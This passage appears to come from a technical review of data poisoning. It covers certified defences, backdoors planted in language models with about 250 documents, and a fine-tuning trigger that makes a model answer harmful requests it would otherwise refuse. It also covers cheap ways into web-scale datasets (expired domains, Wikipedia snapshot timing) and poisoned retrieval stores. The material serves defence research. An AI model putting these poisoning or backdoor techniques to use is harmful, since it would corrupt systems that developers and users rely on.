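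*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) examines the models themselves, calculating how many label flips it takes to change a model's vote when the networks are sufficiently wide. If each model is robust, splitting the data into a few large parts can give a better certificate than splitting it into many small ones. This suggests that dividing the data very finely partly compensates for a pessimistic proof.

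Partitioning works worst when examples depend on each other. A graph neural network learns from items and the links between them, such as papers and their citations, and dividing the data breaks up this information. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) reports that accuracy on one citation dataset fell to just over 20% when the labels were divided into 100 parts. Its own method generally restored accuracy to 70–80%. But when the attacker could poison both labels and links, the data could be divided into only about ten parts, and there was hardly any useful certified accuracy against even one poisoned label or link.

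### PORE: certificates against fake users

A recommender system suggests several items at once, so a certificate can cover part of a list. *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proves that at least $r$ of a user's $N$ recommendations will come from a chosen set, even if an attacker adds up to $e$ fake users with arbitrary ratings. The set can be the items recommended without an attack or the items the user is known to like.

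PORE draws many random samples of $s$ users and builds a small recommender from each. It then recommends to each user the $N$ items that these recommenders suggest to that user most often. If fake users are rare, many of the samples contain none.

Suppose that each small recommender suggests one item, the default setting. Let $p_r$ be the probability that a random sample leads to the $r$-th most frequently suggested item in the chosen set. To leave fewer than $r$ of these items in the list, the attacker has to get at least $N-r+1$ other items above it. Take the strongest $N-r+1$ of the other items and call their probabilities $w_1\le w_2\le\dots$, starting with the weakest. With $n$ honest users, and apart from rounding, PORE certifies $r$ items if

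$$p_r>\min_{1\le c\le N-r+1}\frac{w_1+\dots+w_c+\sigma}{c},\qquad \sigma=\frac{s}{n+e}\cdot\frac{\binom{n+e}{s}}{\binom{n}{s}}-\frac sn.$$

The term $\sigma$ reflects the extra suggestions an attacker could get from samples with fake users. Dividing by $c$ accounts for the attacker having to share them among several items. An earlier proof for classifiers handles one item at a time, and when Jia and colleagues applied it to the largest MovieLens dataset, it certified nothing against even one fake user.

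By this formula, with the default sample size of 200 and $N=10$, PORE can't certify even one recommendation on the smallest MovieLens dataset against more than ten fake users, about 1% of the 943 honest ones. A recommender suggests nothing to users outside its sample, so no $p_r$ can exceed 200/943, or 0.212. As the number of fake users rises from one to ten, $\sigma$ rises from 0.057 to 2.03. The attacker must promote ten items to displace every item in the chosen set, so $\sigma$ is divided by ten. The result is 0.203 for ten fake users, just under the limit, and 0.262 for eleven. Smaller samples would let PORE certify against more fake users, but Jia and colleagues note that they make the system less accurate.

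Unlike DPA, PORE lost almost no accuracy in the tests without an attack. On the smallest dataset, 33.3% of its recommendations were items the user had rated in the held-out data, compared with 33.1% for an ordinary item-based system. On the dataset with 6,040 users, the figures were 26.3% for PORE and 27.0% for the ordinary system. PORE's main burden is computation, since it uses 100,000 small recommenders by default.

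The guarantee does not cover promotion, the most common aim of attackers who create fake profiles. At the default settings, the formula can certify at most eight of ten recommendations even against a single fake user, and a seller needs only one of the other two places to promote an item. Jia and colleagues claim protection only against untargeted attacks and leave targeted ones to future work. A certificate against promotion would have to bound the number of users who are recommended the attacker's item.

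They also let each fake user rate every film, although such users would be easy to detect. Limiting how many films each fake user can rate would narrow the class of attacks and could give larger certificates.

### Exact certification of small models

All the certificates so far are sound, meaning they never give a false assurance, at least within their stated approximations and error rates. They are generally not complete, because a prediction without a certificate may still be safe. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) look for the exact worst case instead in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*.

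One approach is to write the attack, every training step and the final test as a single optimisation problem. Each training example has a variable that is 1 if the attacker changes the example and 0 if not, and the sum of these variables can't exceed the budget. Other constraints describe how each training step changes the model's parameters. Any solution that a general-purpose solver finds is a real attack, and the solver's upper bound on the damage from all possible solutions is a certificate. If an attack does as much damage as the bound allows, it is provably the worst possible.

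The method covers two kinds of attack. In the first, the attacker alters up to a fixed number of examples, with limits on how much the features and labels can change. A label limit of zero gives clean-label attacks, and a feature limit of zero gives label flips. In the second, the attacker replaces examples with arbitrary points from a bounded range. In both, a poisoned example takes the original's place in the training order, and the starting parameters are fixed. The guarantee therefore applies to one training run with one random seed.

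Each model has only a single linear layer, and the training sets contain just 80 flowers, 320 diabetes patients or 100 artificial points. On the artificial points, the solver proved the exact worst case within an hour only for five or fewer label flips. With more flips, it still gave a valid bound, but not necessarily the tightest one.

As shares of the data, these budgets are far larger than DPA's. Budgets in the experiments include five flips out of 100 (5%) and eight replaced flowers out of 80 (10%). Existing incomplete methods for ordinary training certified no accuracy in these tests. Sosnin and colleagues present their method as a way to study the best attacks and to find where faster proofs are too pessimistic. The method cannot currently certify an image classifier of practical size.

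### Are the certified budgets too small?

The main objection to certificates is that real attackers can exceed the budgets they cover. The nine insertions that DPA certifies against on CIFAR-10 are 0.018% of the data, while the benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues allowed 500 poisoned images when the victim trained from scratch.

Better proofs may not help much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs $m$ clean examples to make accurate predictions, then the number of poisoned examples that a training set of $N$ can tolerate is roughly proportional to $N/m$. If 1,000 images are needed, a dataset of 50,000 could tolerate only some constant multiple of 50 poisoned images. If the conjecture is right, DPA and Finite Aggregation are already within a constant factor of the best possible defence when they use the most data-efficient learner. Defending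 against larger budgets would then depend on models that learn from fewer examples. This is consistent with the good results on digits and label flips.

Some attacks do use budgets this small. StingRay needed seven examples on average against the exploit predictor, and poisoning a language model may take a small, roughly constant number of documents. But DPA's limit is on the number of poisoned examples, so an attacker who controls a tiny share of a large dataset can still exceed it. In a dataset of a million images in 1,000 classes, 0.01% is 100 images. Withstanding them would take about 200 models even if the vote were unanimous, and each model would have only five images per class.

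A partitioned defence may also work against attacks that exceed its certified budget. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested 20 language models that voted on each word, after an attacker had poisoned 10% of the preference data (records of which of two answers people prefer). In one test, the attack succeeded 24.3% of the time against a single model and 1.6% against the group. No certificate applies here, because an attack of this size can reach all 20 parts of the training data. The test also used an existing attack, and an adaptive one might succeed more often, as adaptive attacks did against the sanitisers.

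Steinhardt and colleagues point out that a defence can survive every known attack and still fail against a cleverer one, so only a certificate can rule out an adaptive attack. That assurance depends on choosing the right distance, because a certificate covers only the changes the distance measures. DPA's certificate does not cover tampering with the training code, and the label-flip version's does not cover a change to even one image. A defender therefore still has to decide which parts of the system an attacker could reach.

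## Language models: budgets counted in documents, and poisoned retrieval stores

Outside data reaches a language model at several stages. During pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text, much of it from the public web. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller set of requests and good answers, often supplied by outside contractors. Developers may then train the model on preference data so that it gives the kind of answer people prefer. After training, an application may search a collection of documents for passages relevant to a user's question and add them to the model's input.

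Anyone with a website can try to get text into the pretraining data. Tampering with fine-tuning or preference data usually requires infiltrating a contractor or posing as a rater. The retrieval store may be the easiest to reach if it includes public pages, shared files or other outside material.

### Specifications and metrics for attacks on training

Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, analysed 65 papers on attacks that corrupt training. Their threat model describes an attack by four choices:

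- the poison set, meaning the examples that the attacker alters
- the trigger function, meaning how the attacker alters them
- the poison behaviour, meaning what the attacker wants the model to do
- the deployment, meaning whether the attacker supplies only data or also tampers with the training procedure, and whether inputs need a trigger at the time of use

Each of the first three can be "concrete" or "meta". A concrete trigger is a fixed change to the text, such as inserting a particular word. A meta-trigger is a property that many texts can share, such as an unusual sentence structure. A meta poison set might contain every request about politics. In one attack of this kind, 100 to 500 politically slanted answers were enough to shift a model's answers to requests outside the examples it had trained on.

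The distinction helps to predict which defences will fail.

| Defence | What it does | Evidence in its favour | Known weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ONION | Deletes words if the text reads more fluently without them | Stopped a few attacks | Several trigger words at once; grammatical phrases; triggers based on syntax or style |
| Back-translation | Translates the input into Chinese and back | Weakened syntactic triggers | Attacks with no trigger |
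| CUBE | Looks for unusual clusters in the model's internal representations | Worked against style triggers | Multiple triggers; clean-label attacks |
| Fine-pruning and fine-mixing | Combines fine-tuning with removing parameters or mixing in those of the original model | Worked in all four papers that tested either method | Few tests |

ONION looks for words that don't fit, so it suits concrete triggers and fails against most meta-triggers. But a concrete trigger can be a natural-sounding phrase, so a defender can't tell from the category alone whether ONION will work.

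Fendley and colleagues also define metrics for comparing attacks. Suppose there are $n$ test inputs $x_i$ with the trigger, and $F$ scores from 0 to 1 how well the output of the poisoned model $M$ matches the attacker's aim. With $y_i$ as the normal correct output, the attack success rate is

$$\mathrm{ASR}(M)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}F(y_i,M(x_i)).$$

Persistence is the same rate after someone has changed the model, for instance by fine-tuning it on clean data. Clean performance measures how well the model works on ordinary inputs. Two further metrics measure how hard the poisoned data and the poisoned model are to detect. Separate metrics are useful because some researchers call an attack "stealthy" when it is hard to detect, and others when it poisons little data.

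Fendley and colleagues' metric for clean-label attacks, "human label disagreement", needs correcting. As printed, it adds one for each poisoned example whose label a person would agree with, so a perfectly clean-label attack would get the highest disagreement score.

The last metric is efficiency, which relates an attack's success to its poison rate, the number of poisoned training examples divided by the total. An attack that needs to poison 0.1% of the data counts as more efficient than one that needs to poison 1%. This comparison works if both attacks are on the same dataset, but it can mislead when the datasets differ in size.

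### A near-constant number of documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the share of poisoned data is the right measure. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, which earlier research had recommended as optimal. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text at random positions and repeated each combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

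The implanted backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, the trigger and a run of random tokens. Souly and colleagues chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas many other backdoors only become measurable after fine-tuning. They measured success by the rise in perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is. A rise of more than 50 indicated noticeable degradation.

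The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of training in large and small models, after about the same number of poisoned documents. The extra clean text did not protect the largest model, which had by then processed over 20 times as much of it as the smallest.

Poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The next table shows this total as a share of the recommended amount of training data. It also shows how many such documents an attacker would need to fill 0.1% of the data, the share used in an earlier pretraining experiment.

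| | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 600 million | 13 billion |
| Training tokens | 12 billion | 260 billion |
| 250 documents as a share of tokens | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
| Documents needed to fill 0.1% | about 7,100 | about 155,000 |

In the experiments, 250 documents were enough to poison both the smallest and the largest model, even though the 0.1% assumption implies that the largest is 22 times as hard to poison as the smallest.

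Defenders can also be misled by thinking in percentages. If a developer lets no single source supply more than 0.001% of the training tokens, the limit for the smallest model is about 71 documents of this length, fewer than the 100 that failed. For the largest model, it is about 1,550, six times as many as the attack needed. The rule would therefore stop a single-source attack on the smallest model but not on the largest, though a developer might expect the larger dataset to be safer.

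More clean text probably gives little protection because it rarely contains the trigger, so it provides almost no examples that contradict the backdoor. Rare words in SpamBayes and products with few ratings are vulnerable for the same reason. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset any dilution. If the attacker instead wanted to change the model's answers on a subject that many honest documents discuss, the number of poisoned documents might have to grow with the dataset, but the experiments did not test this.

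### Changes to the behaviour and the stage of training

Souly and colleagues repeated the test with a different behaviour, in which the model switches from English to German after a trigger. To save computation, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. Models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples switched languages about equally often, even though the amount of clean data differed greatly.

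How the poisoned examples were spread across training batches also mattered. Training processes examples in batches and adjusts the model's parameters after each batch. When many poisoned examples were in the same batch, the attack needed more of them in total. The researchers suggest that the model needs a certain number of adjustments on poisoned data, and crowded batches provide fewer adjustments for the same number of examples. They don't expect a realistic attack to produce such crowded batches.

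The number of poisoned examples mattered most in fine-tuning too. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service gave similar results. In the Llama experiments, though, the training data always contained equal numbers of refusals and poisoned examples. Only the number of harmless requests increased independently, so the results don't show whether a much larger set of refusals would have weakened the backdoor.

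The main limitation that Souly and colleagues acknowledge is that they did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive realistic fine-tuning and safety training. When they continued training on clean text, the language-switching backdoor gradually weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. Earlier studies disagree about how well backdoors persist. Souly and colleagues also tested only a few simple behaviours, and more complex ones, such as an AI agent acting harmfully in a particular situation, might require more poisoned data. Their finding therefore covers only how many documents it takes to implant a simple backdoor, which is one step in attacking a finished product.

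Under Deep Partition Aggregation, a certificate against even 250 inserted documents would leave each model with little training data. The method would need a unanimous vote from 500 models to guarantee that those documents could not change a prediction. Dividing the largest model's 260 billion tokens among 500 models would give each 520 million, less than a tenth of the smallest training set in these experiments.

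### What it cost to get into web-scale data

An attacker also has to get the documents into the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, estimated the price of doing so. They mostly studied collections of captioned images, such as LAION-400M, whose publishers distribute it as a list of web addresses, so users have to download the images from the original sites.

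Some of those sites' domain names expire, and anyone can then buy them and serve different images to later downloaders. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the curator and the downloader see different content. In 2023, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, for \$60 a year. The attacker could not change the captions, so the researchers chose 1,000 images whose captions already suited the attack, 0.00025% of the data, and replaced them in a private copy of the dataset. A model trained on this copy misclassified a chosen image 60% of the time. A real attacker would have to buy the domains hosting suitable images, and the researchers allowed \$1,000 for that instead of \$60.

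Their other attack, called frontrunning, exploits the snapshots that Wikipedia publishes for reuse. Moderators usually remove vandalism within minutes, but an edit made just before a snapshot stays in that copy permanently. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate from this research that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens.

Each attack has its own defence:

- Against split-view poisoning, the publisher can release cryptographic hashes, which Vassilev and colleagues also recommend.
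- Against frontrunning, the publisher can take pages in a random order or wait long enough for moderators to correct them before including them.

Hash checks also reject images with harmless changes, such as resizing. In a copy of LAION-400M downloaded about five months after its release, 175 million images differed noticeably from the originals, so a strict check would have discarded over 40% of the dataset. The researchers checked a sample of the affected domains and found none that looked malicious. Hashes don't help either if the content was malicious when the publisher first collected it.

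The low prices show that poisoning web data was feasible in 2023, but publishing 250 pages might not put 250 documents in a training set, because developers filter web text and may use only part of it. If a developer kept one page in ten at random, an attacker would need to publish about 2,500 pages to get 250 included. A filter that targets gibberish could raise that number much further.

### Poisoned retrieval stores

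Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and gives them to a language model along with the question. This lets an application use current or private information without retraining the model, but it also lets an attacker who can write to the collection influence the answers.

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies 64 papers on attacks, 56 on defences and 15 on evaluation. It sorts attacks by the surface where the attacker first acts and defences by the layer where the defender acts, and pairs each surface with a layer.

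| Attack surface | Papers | Defence layer | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1: the stored documents | 42 | L1: control, tracing and repair of the store | 4 |
| S2: the search | 5 | L2: safer search and ranking | 12 |
| S3: the passages given to the model | 1 | L3: isolation of passages and more robust answers | 21 |
| S4: extraction of private documents | 16 | L4: access control and privacy | 19 |

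Each paper's attack also has an objective (integrity, availability or confidentiality) and a scope. The scope is T1 if the attacker knows the target questions or records in advance, and T2 if the attacker wants an effect across many unknown ones. For example, a T1 attacker might want one particular question answered wrongly, while a T2 attacker might want to change the answers to any question about a company.

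Xu and colleagues identify three mismatches between attacks and defences. They count 42 attacks on the stored documents but only four defences that work directly on the store. Of the 64 attacks, 31 have a T2 scope, compared with two of the 56 defences. Many defences at L2 and L3 look for abnormal text, while newer attacks use fluent passages that fit the rest of the collection.

A defence need not act where the attack began, so the difference between 42 and four is less alarming than it looks. A poisoned document does no harm until the search finds it and the model uses it, so L2 and L3 defences can also stop S1 attacks. The proportions in the wider literature may also differ, because experts chose 132 of the 552 papers that met the survey's criteria and then added three. The mismatch in the signals that defences look for is a more direct weakness, similar to the difficulty of detecting AUSH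 profiles, which largely consist of real people's ratings.

### From a poisoned passage to a defence

PoisonedRAG, one of the attacks in the survey, is S1 and T1, with integrity as its objective. The attacker knows the question, chooses a false answer and adds a few passages to the store. Each passage must resemble the question closely enough for the search to retrieve it, and must lead the model to the false answer. With five passages per question, the attack succeeded 97% of the time on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions.

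RobustRAG defends against this attack at L3. It leaves the poisoned passages in the store, but processes the retrieved passages in isolation and then combines the results, so the poisoned ones cannot influence how the model reads the others. If enough clean passages support the right answer, a limited number of poisoned ones cannot change it. The method resembles Deep Partition Aggregation, except that it isolates passages when answering a question instead of isolating examples during training.

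The guarantee depends on how many of the retrieved passages are malicious. If a system retrieves ten passages and one is malicious, the other nine can outweigh it. But if all five of PoisonedRAG's passages are among the ten, the clean passages no longer outnumber the malicious ones and the certificate does not apply. A larger store offers little protection. Five passages can dominate the results for one question whether the store holds a thousand documents or a million, so the percentage of poisoned data is again a poor measure of the threat.

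Within its limits, RobustRAG certified correct answers to 69–71% of multiple-choice questions on one test and 31–38% of questions that required a written answer. Xu and colleagues warn against comparing these figures directly with PoisonedRAG's 97%, which is the success rate of one attack using five passages, whereas the defence figures are guarantees against any attack within a particular bound. RobustRAG is also one of the few defences that researchers have evaluated against an attacker who knows about it.

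Xu and colleagues give RobustRAG a T1 scope because its tests used fixed questions. Its guarantee could still help against a T2 attacker, since it holds for any question whose retrieved passages meet the condition, whether or not the attacker knew the question in advance. There is no measurement of how many questions in a realistic mixture would meet that condition.

*Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (Apurba, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence meant to stop poisoned documents earlier, during the search. The system classifies network traffic by retrieving descriptions of similar past traffic, and the attacker adds records of malicious traffic labelled "benign". The defence penalises each retrieved record for low similarity to the query, for a label that doesn't fit its content, and for text that looks like an instruction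 to the model. It then moves suspicious records down the ranking instead of deleting them.

The label check did most of the work. A record's embedding is a list of numbers that represents its content. If $\delta_\ell$ is the distance from the embedding to the average for the record's stated class, and $\delta_{\min}$ is the distance to the nearest class average, the penalty is essentially

$$s=\frac{\delta_\ell-\delta_{\min}}{\delta_\ell}.$$

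Suppose a malicious record labelled "benign" is 0.8 from the benign average and 0.2 from the average for its true class. The penalty is 0.75, and the system subtracts 30% of it, or 0.225, from the record's search score. The attacker could avoid this by making the content look more benign, but the record would then be less likely to appear when the system searches for malicious traffic.

Recovery, measured relative to the undefended system's performance on clean data, was 1.0 when 1% of the records were poisoned and 0.57 when 30% were. But the system was weak even without an attack, scoring 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a conventional classifier scored 0.68 on the same traffic. Apurba and colleagues describe 30% as an extreme test and consider single-document attacks arguably more realistic, so they also tested one or two poisoned documents. In a store of 2,000 documents, 1% is 20 documents,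 which could fill a search's results if they all concerned the same kind of traffic but might have no effect if scattered at random.

### Whether this counts as data poisoning

Poisoning a retrieval store does not change what the language model has learned, so the victim's parameters $\theta^*$ in the two-level formula stay the same whatever the attacker adds. Fendley and colleagues would exclude such an attack from their review, which covers only attacks on training or fine-tuning. The predictive classes in the NIST taxonomy also involve training data or the model's parameters.

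*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) instead groups poisoning with other attacks that use data to compromise a model, including jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get around a model's restrictions. This class is not limited to attacks on training, and it is too broad to help much with choosing a defence.

Recommender systems provide a better argument for calling these attacks poisoning. A user-based recommender has no trained parameters and only looks up similar users, yet researchers call inserting fake profiles poisoning. A retrieval store works similarly, with documents in place of profiles. In both cases, the attacker plants data in advance, and the data affects other people until someone removes it.

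The defences overlap as well. The label check by Apurba and colleagues is similar to the one in Deep k-NN, and RobustRAG is similar to partitioning.

The main practical difference between poisoned retrieval stores and poisoned training data is in recovery. Once an operator has identified a poisoned document in a store, deleting it stops it from affecting later searches. Two of the four L1 defences help identify such documents by tracing a wrong answer back to the passages responsible. If the document was in the training data, deleting it leaves the trained model unchanged, so the developer has to retrain or repair the model. An organisation that uses the same documents for retrieval and training has to delete the poisoned document from the store and also retrain or repair the model.

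The most accurate term for attacks on retrieval stores therefore seems to be "stored-data poisoning", with "training-data poisoning" kept for attacks that change the model's parameters. But a defender who ignored retrieval stores because they involve no training would miss an attack that works much like fake profiles.

### A cryptographic definition

Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, try to define attacks more exactly. Cryptographers often define security through a game whose rules set what the attacker may see and do and what counts as winning. A system is secure if no efficient attacker wins much more often than a baseline.

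Villa and colleagues describe an AI system by two procedures. LEARN produces a model from data, in one or more rounds, and INFER produces a result from the model, a prompt and a context, which can include retrieved documents. A predicate $\phi$ states whether the result is acceptable. The attacker has some combination of four abilities:

- to see the model
- to change the data in chosen rounds of LEARN
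- to choose the context for INFER
- to query the model without seeing inside it

The attacker wins by making the model produce an unacceptable result. Since a model can fail without an attack, the definition subtracts ordinary failures. If the system gives an acceptable result with probability at least $p$ when nobody interferes, the attacker's advantage is

$$\mathrm{Adv}=\Pr[\text{the attacker wins}]-(1-p).$$

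If $p=0.95$ and an attacker wins 60% of the time, the advantage is 0.55. A system is $\varepsilon$-secure against a set of abilities if no efficient attacker with those abilities has an advantage above $\varepsilon$. The definition is useful, but nobody can calculate $\varepsilon$ for a real language model this way. Villa and colleagues state that $\phi$ cannot be implemented, because no program can decide in general whether an answer is correct, useful and harmless.

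They also classify attacks in a six-column table. The next table gives three rows from it and adds one they do not include, for a poisoned retrieval store.

| Attack | Vector | Phase | Knowledge | Goals | Persistence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Data | Learning | Not specified | Integrity, availability | Persistent | Supply chain |
| Backdoor | Data | Learning | Not specified | Integrity | Persistent | Supply chain |
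| Prompt injection | Prompt | Inference | White-, grey- or black-box | Confidentiality | Transient | User or third party |
| Poisoned store (added here) | Prompt | Inference | Black-box | Integrity | Lasts until removal | Third party |

Vector means the kind of data the attacker changes, and "prompt" covers everything sent to the model at the time of use. In all six rows of the original table, attacks during learning use training data and persist, while attacks during inference use the prompt and end with the session, so any one of vector, phase and persistence determines the other two. A poisoned store breaks this pattern because it acts during inference but can affect many later sessions. The persistence column is therefore more useful than the original table suggests, because operators can use it to see that ending a session won't stop the attack.

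The source column records who the attacker is, which the FAIL model leaves out. A defender could use it to decide whether to check suppliers or outside contributors. But "supply chain" covers anyone with access to the training data, so it doesn't distinguish a website owner from a fine-tuning contractor, who would call for different checks. The knowledge column is less precise than FAIL, and the table lists grey-box attackers although the games don't model them. The text is also inconsistent about data corruption, since the attacker can change LEARN in one sentence and INFER in another.

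No column records the attacker's budget. In the game, an attacker who can tamper with a round of learning can replace all of that round's data, so poisoning 250 documents and poisoning 250 million count as the same ability. Similarly, an attacker who can tamper with INFER chooses the whole context, so the game cannot express RobustRAG's condition that most of the evidence comes from unpoisoned passages.

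The definition can be corrected through its second predicate, $\psi$, which cancels wins that are too easy, such as training a model on the claim that elephants can fly and then asking whether they can. Villa and colleagues allow $\psi$ to depend on how the attacker changed the data, so a defender could make it cancel any win that required more than $B$ altered documents. An equivalent rule could limit the number of malicious passages in the context. For the pretraining backdoors that Souly and colleagues tested, $B$ should be a fixed number of documents, because a fixed percentage would allow the attacker more documents as the training set grew.
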